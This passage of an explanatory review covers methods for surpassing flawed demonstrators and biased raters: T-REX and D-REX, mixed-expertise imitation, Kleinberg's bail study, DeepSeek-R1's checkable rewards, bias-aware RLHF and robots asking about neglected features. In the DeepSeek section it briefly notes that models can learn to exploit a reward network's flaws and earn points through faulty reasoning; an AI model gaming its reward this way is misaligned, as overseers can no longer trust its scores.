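The room for improvement is the best policy's expected reward minus the demonstrator's. The planning error measures how far the learned policy's behaviour is from the best policy's, ε is the largest error in the learned reward for any situation, and γ is the discount factor. If ε is 0.1 and γ is 0.9, the last term is 2, so the guarantee applies only to demonstrators whose expected reward is more than 2 points below the best policy's. A poor demonstrator is therefore easier to surpass than a good one if the learned reward is equally accurate for both.

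T-REX still has to train a policy through practice with the learned rewards. A later method, *TROFI* (2025), applies the same loss to a ranked part of a dataset, then labels the whole dataset with the learned rewards so that a policy can be trained on the recorded data instead.

### Making a ranking out of noise

Ranking demonstrations is tedious, and old recordings often come without rankings. The companion paper's method, D-REX, generates rankings automatically. It clones the demonstrator, runs the clone with increasing amounts of random noise in its actions, and ranks each run above those with more noise. It gives these rankings to T-REX. Brown and colleagues report that D-REX could significantly outperform the demonstrator on simulated robots and Atari games, and that to their knowledge it was the first method to do so without rewards, human rankings or other supervision.

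D-REX assumes that the demonstrator does better than chance and that noise makes the clone worse. The commuter, for example, takes the bridge on 7 days in 10, and the clone copies this. As noise replaces more of the clone's choices with coin tosses, the share of trips by the bridge falls from 70% towards 50%. Bridge trips are therefore more common in the runs with less noise, so D-REX learns a higher reward for the bridge. A policy trained on that reward takes the bridge every day and saves the 3 minutes.

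Suppose that a hidden sign sends the commuter onto the ring road on 6 days in 10. The clone's journey takes 26 minutes on average, while choosing by coin toss would average 25. Adding noise therefore shortens the clone's average journey, but D-REX still ranks the noisy runs lower. It therefore learns a reward that favours the ring road, and the resulting policy takes that road every day, for an average of 30 minutes. A low sampling temperature would also make the clone repeat the mistake every day.

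D-REX can correct some systematic mistakes. If a driver always goes too slowly on an empty road, noise makes the car swerve and lose even more time. The learned reward may therefore favour covering ground quickly, and a policy that maximises it would drive faster than the demonstrator. D-REX extrapolates the change from random behaviour to the demonstrator's, so it can correct people who change the right things but not by enough. If the change is in the wrong direction, D-REX makes the mistake worse.

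### Demonstrators of unequal skill

When several people demonstrate a task, differences between them can provide something like a ranking. *Imitating the Imperfect* models each person's recorded choices as a mixture of good and poor behaviour, much as Sriraman and colleagues do, but gives each person their own level of expertise, the share of their choices that came from the best policy. The good and poor behaviour are the same for everyone. The learner is given neither the levels of expertise nor labels showing which choices are good.

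The method starts by training a network to guess who made each choice. Suppose one driver makes good choices 90% of the time, another does so 10% of the time, and each contributes half the record. A good choice then has a 90% chance of coming from the first driver, and a poor one has a 10% chance. Guessing who made each choice therefore also sorts the choices into two groups. The learner begins with random values for the drivers' expertise, sorts the choices, and counts how many of each driver's choices are in the "good" group. It uses these counts as its new values and repeats. Its final scores serve as rewards for a policy that learns by trial and error.

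The record doesn't show which group is good. Swapping the labels turns a driver who chose well 90% of the time into one who chose well 10% of the time, without changing any of the choices. This is a small-scale version of the reversed goals in Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem. Asking an expert about a few choices solves the problem. The main experiments used five questions, but one worked about as well.

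Those experiments used six simulated demonstrators for each of four simulated robots. The poor behaviour came from a half-trained policy, so the errors had a pattern. However, an earlier method, *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, treats errors as random actions. The table compares average rewards in the harder test, where only 5% to 15% of each demonstrator's choices were good.

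| Robot | Poor policy | Best rival method | New method | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1,266 | 1,473 | 5,932 | 6,766 |
| HalfCheetah | 4,030 | 3,976 | 7,335 | 15,948 |
| Swimmer | 42 | 49 | 195 | 340 |
| Walker2d | 554 | 1,140 | 2,962 | 5,639 |

The new method did far better than a policy that copied its demonstrators, but it never matched the best policy, whose choices were already in the record. The method can find good behaviour that someone has shown, but it does not discover anything better.

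The method sorted choices almost perfectly when expertise ranged from 10% to 90%, but struggled when the demonstrators were similar. In the harder Ant test, it overestimated everyone's expertise by about ten percentage points, and at first only 52% of the choices it labelled good were good. Further training raised this to 98%, but the researchers had set one parameter to the true share of good choices, 10%, which a real user wouldn't know. When they set it to 20%, the reward fell from 5,932 to 1,757.

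The method also can't detect mistakes that everyone makes equally often. If all drivers miss the turning for the bridge at the same rate, knowing who was driving doesn't help you tell whether the route was right. The method could even put a mistake in the good group if skilled people make it more often, as they do with blunders in some chess positions.

### Scores from the world

A measured outcome can reveal a mistake even if everyone makes it. *Going Beyond Expert Performance via Deep Implicit Imitation Reinforcement Learning* describes a learner that watches an expert but also receives a score for its own actions. It sees only the situations the expert passed through, so it infers each of the expert's actions by finding one of its own that had a similar effect. Then it decides how much to learn from the expert, using the weight

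w = σ(c · [Q(expert's action) − Q(own action)]).

Here Q is the learner's current estimate of the total future score after an action, c sets how sharply the weight responds to differences in Q, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. With c = 1, the weight is 88% if the expert's action is estimated to be 2 points better and 12% if it is estimated to be 2 points worse. The learner reduces the weight further when it has little experience of the situation or the expert's action is uncertain.

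The researchers tested this on five simplified Atari games, using demonstrations from programs whose training had stopped early. In four games, the learner scored 24% to 130% higher than DQN, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, after the same five million steps. In the fifth, Freeway, the two did about equally well because DQN could easily find a good policy without demonstrations. DQN had access to the same scores, so the learner's advantage came from the demonstrations, which guided its early training. The learner then used the scores to improve on the demonstrations.

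The method needs a score that captures the goal and a learner that is free to try alternatives, which is easy to arrange in a video game but often impossible elsewhere.

### Outcomes that nobody sees

In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues studied judges in New York City who decided whether defendants should wait for trial at home or in jail. State law required the judges to consider only the risk that a defendant wouldn't return to court. The researchers trained an algorithm on past cases to predict this risk and asked whether its predictions would have led to better decisions than the judges made.

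A defendant in jail can't miss a court date, so the records contain no outcome for anyone the judges detained. Predictions based on similar defendants the judges released may be misleading. Suppose a judge detains a man because of how he behaves in court, which the file doesn't mention. If people with similar files usually returned to court, the algorithm may wrongly count his detention as a mistake.

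Kleinberg and colleagues partly solved this by comparing lenient judges with strict ones. The courts assigned cases almost at random, so both kinds of judge saw similar defendants. Suppose lenient judges release 90 people in every 100 and strict judges release 80. The algorithm can pick the 10 riskiest of the lenient judges' 90 to detain. The records show which of the 90 missed court, so the researchers can count how many of the remaining 80 did and compare that with the number among the strict judges' 80. The method can't test whether the algorithm should release someone whom even the lenient judges detained.

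That required estimating the missing outcomes. The simulations suggested that the algorithm could reduce crime, which here mainly meant failing to appear in court, by up to about 25% without detaining more people, or reduce detentions by up to about 42% without increasing crime. The judges had also released nearly half of the 1% of defendants the algorithm rated riskiest. Strictness or leniency can't explain that, because any judge who ranked the risks correctly would detain these people first.

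This comparison depends on choosing the right goal, though it doesn't require a theory of judges' psychology. A judge may also care about violent crime, racial fairness or a defendant's job, so a decision that looks mistaken by one measure may serve another aim. Kleinberg and colleagues checked several such aims and found that the algorithm could improve on the judges by those measures too, but they could check only aims they had thought of and could measure.

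### Answers that a computer can check

Language models first learn to imitate human writing, including its errors. In mathematics and programming, a computer can check their answers, and training on the results of these checks can make them better than many of the people they learned from. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a model called R1-Zero that was trained on problems with checkable answers, without first being trained to imitate worked solutions.

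The model writes a group of attempts at each problem, and a simple program scores them, mainly by whether the final answer is right. Training then makes the better attempts more likely and the others less likely, in proportion to

advantage = (score − group average) / group standard deviation.

If 4 of 16 attempts are right and score 1 point each, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right attempt has an advantage of 1.73, and each wrong one −0.58. On the 2024 AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition for school students, the model's accuracy rose from 15.6% to over 70%, above the average for human competitors.

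The scoring program needs no model of human error. A common algebra mistake leads to a wrong answer as surely as a rare one, so training discourages both. Checkable answers can therefore remove systematic biases that pooling many people's answers would preserve. But the model being trained must sometimes get the answer right. If all 16 attempts at a problem fail, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from that problem.

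A check also covers only what it measures, so an attempt that reaches the right number by faulty reasoning still earns the point. Many tasks have no check because no program can determine whether a letter will comfort a friend or a city plan will suit its residents. DeepSeek avoided using another neural network to score R1-Zero's reasoning because models can learn to exploit such a network's flaws. It did use reward models trained on preferences for general helpfulness in the later R1 model, because it had no simple rule to apply there.

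### When the raters are biased

Developers commonly use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) for tasks like these. People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and the language model learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. This means the people giving feedback only have to recognise the best answer, even if they couldn't write it themselves.

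People sometimes can't tell which answer is right. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* gives the example of Linda, a fictional woman who studied philosophy and campaigned for social justice. Most people say she is more likely to be a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller. This can't be right, because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. If people with this intuition rate a chatbot's answers to this question, the reward model learns to prefer the wrong answer.

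Developers usually assume that raters are Boltzmann-rational, with the same β for every comparison. Suppose three-quarters of raters prefer the wrong answer to the Linda problem. The best-fitting reward function scores that answer above the right one, by 1.1 points if β is 1 and by 11 points if β is 0.1. No positive value of β puts the right answer ahead. Adding raters doesn't help either, because pooling their judgments removes only errors that people don't share.

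The paper's solution is to give each comparison its own β:

β = σ(k · [θ − D]),

where σ is again the logistic function, D is a language model's estimate of the probability that the preferred answer reflects a cognitive bias, θ is the level at which β falls to one half, and k sets how quickly it falls. With θ = 0.5 and k = 10, for example, a preference with a D of 0.9 gets a β of 0.02, and one with a D of 0.1 gets 0.98. Three biased ratings then have a combined weight of about 0.05 against 0.98 for the single correct one, so the right answer comes out ahead.

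D depends on both the question and the answer the rater preferred. If the method discounted every rating of a question like Linda's, it would also discard the most useful ratings, which come from people who avoided the mistake.

The researchers' main test used about 29,000 questions designed to trigger 29 biases. They paired the least biased answer to each question with the most biased one and simulated ratings that favoured the biased answer by three to one. Mistral-7B, a small open language model, chose the least biased answer 42.4% of the time before training. After training with varying β, it did so 67.6% of the time, compared with about 2% when β was fixed at 1. Other fixed values and random values did no better. The table shows results for other levels of bias.

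| Biased ratings for each correct one | Fixed β | Varying β |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

A second model, Qwen3-8B, improved from 45.8% to 60.0%. On a smaller set of 205 questions, the method again did much better than a fixed β. Its gain of 8.3 percentage points over the untrained model wasn't statistically significant, since the test used only 21 questions.

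These gains depended on whether the language model that estimated D could detect the bias. It correctly picked the more biased of two answers 82.2% of the time overall. For the 21 biases where it was right more than 85% of the time, training with varying β beat training with a fixed β by over 80 percentage points. For the four where it was right less than 55% of the time, the difference was at most one point. The language model serves as the mistake model here, so training can correct only the mistakes that model can detect.

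The researchers also needed some correct answers to set the method up. They used 20 labelled examples of each bias to reverse the judge's verdicts where it was usually wrong, and they chose k and θ by how well the results separated correct answers from biased ones. They could do this because the questions had known answers. It would be much harder when judging which of two condolence letters is kinder, where an unusual preference could be a bias or a matter of taste. The paper acknowledges that letting a language model overrule people's stated preferences risks paternalism, but argues that the method does so only where psychologists have long found people to be less rational.

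### Asking about what the demonstrations left out

A system can try to ask people better questions instead of reinterpreting their answers. Someone who teaches a robot to carry coffee may keep the mug well away from a laptop but forget to keep it away from people. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, treat this as a lapse of attention. Their robot sorts the features of the task into those the person demonstrated well, those they neglected and those that don't matter. It detects neglect from how the demonstrations vary, and a language model helps identify which features are irrelevant.

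The robot then revises its beliefs about how much the person cares about each feature. It keeps what it learned about the laptop, discards what it inferred about distance from people, and assumes that an apple on the table is unimportant. Next, it shows the person two possible movements and asks which is better. It picks the pair whose answer should reduce its uncertainty most. Since it is most uncertain about the neglected feature, the two movements usually differ in their distance from people. It can also tell the person which feature to concentrate on.

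In simulations with one or two neglected features, the edited beliefs improved the robot's choice of movements by an average of 13.0% after five questions, compared with a standard method that kept the misleading inferences. The largest gain was 30.8%, after four questions. Just discarding the irrelevant features helped less, so it seems that much of the benefit comes from ignoring the misleading inferences drawn from careless demonstrations.

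Twelve people then answered ten questions about each of two versions of the coffee task. The edited beliefs and the advice on what to focus on each significantly improved what the robot learned, and they worked best together. The advice also made the questions easier to answer. But the researchers told participants what the robot should achieve, so participants didn't have to reveal their own goals. The robot also knew which feature was neglected, whereas in ordinary use it would have to guess.

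In simulations with one neglected feature, the version that directed attention to a single feature improved quickly and then got worse. The answers to its questions showed how people felt about distance from the mug, but not how to balance that against protecting the laptop. One participant was unsure how much to prioritise the named feature over the others. Merker and colleagues suggest broadening the person's attention as the robot becomes more certain, but leave this to future work.

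The robot also asks only about what the person appears to neglect. A person who keeps forgetting about distance will hold the mug at many different distances, which the robot can detect. But someone who misjudges distance and always holds the mug slightly too close will probably look like a careful teacher who prefers that distance, so the robot would have little reason to ask.
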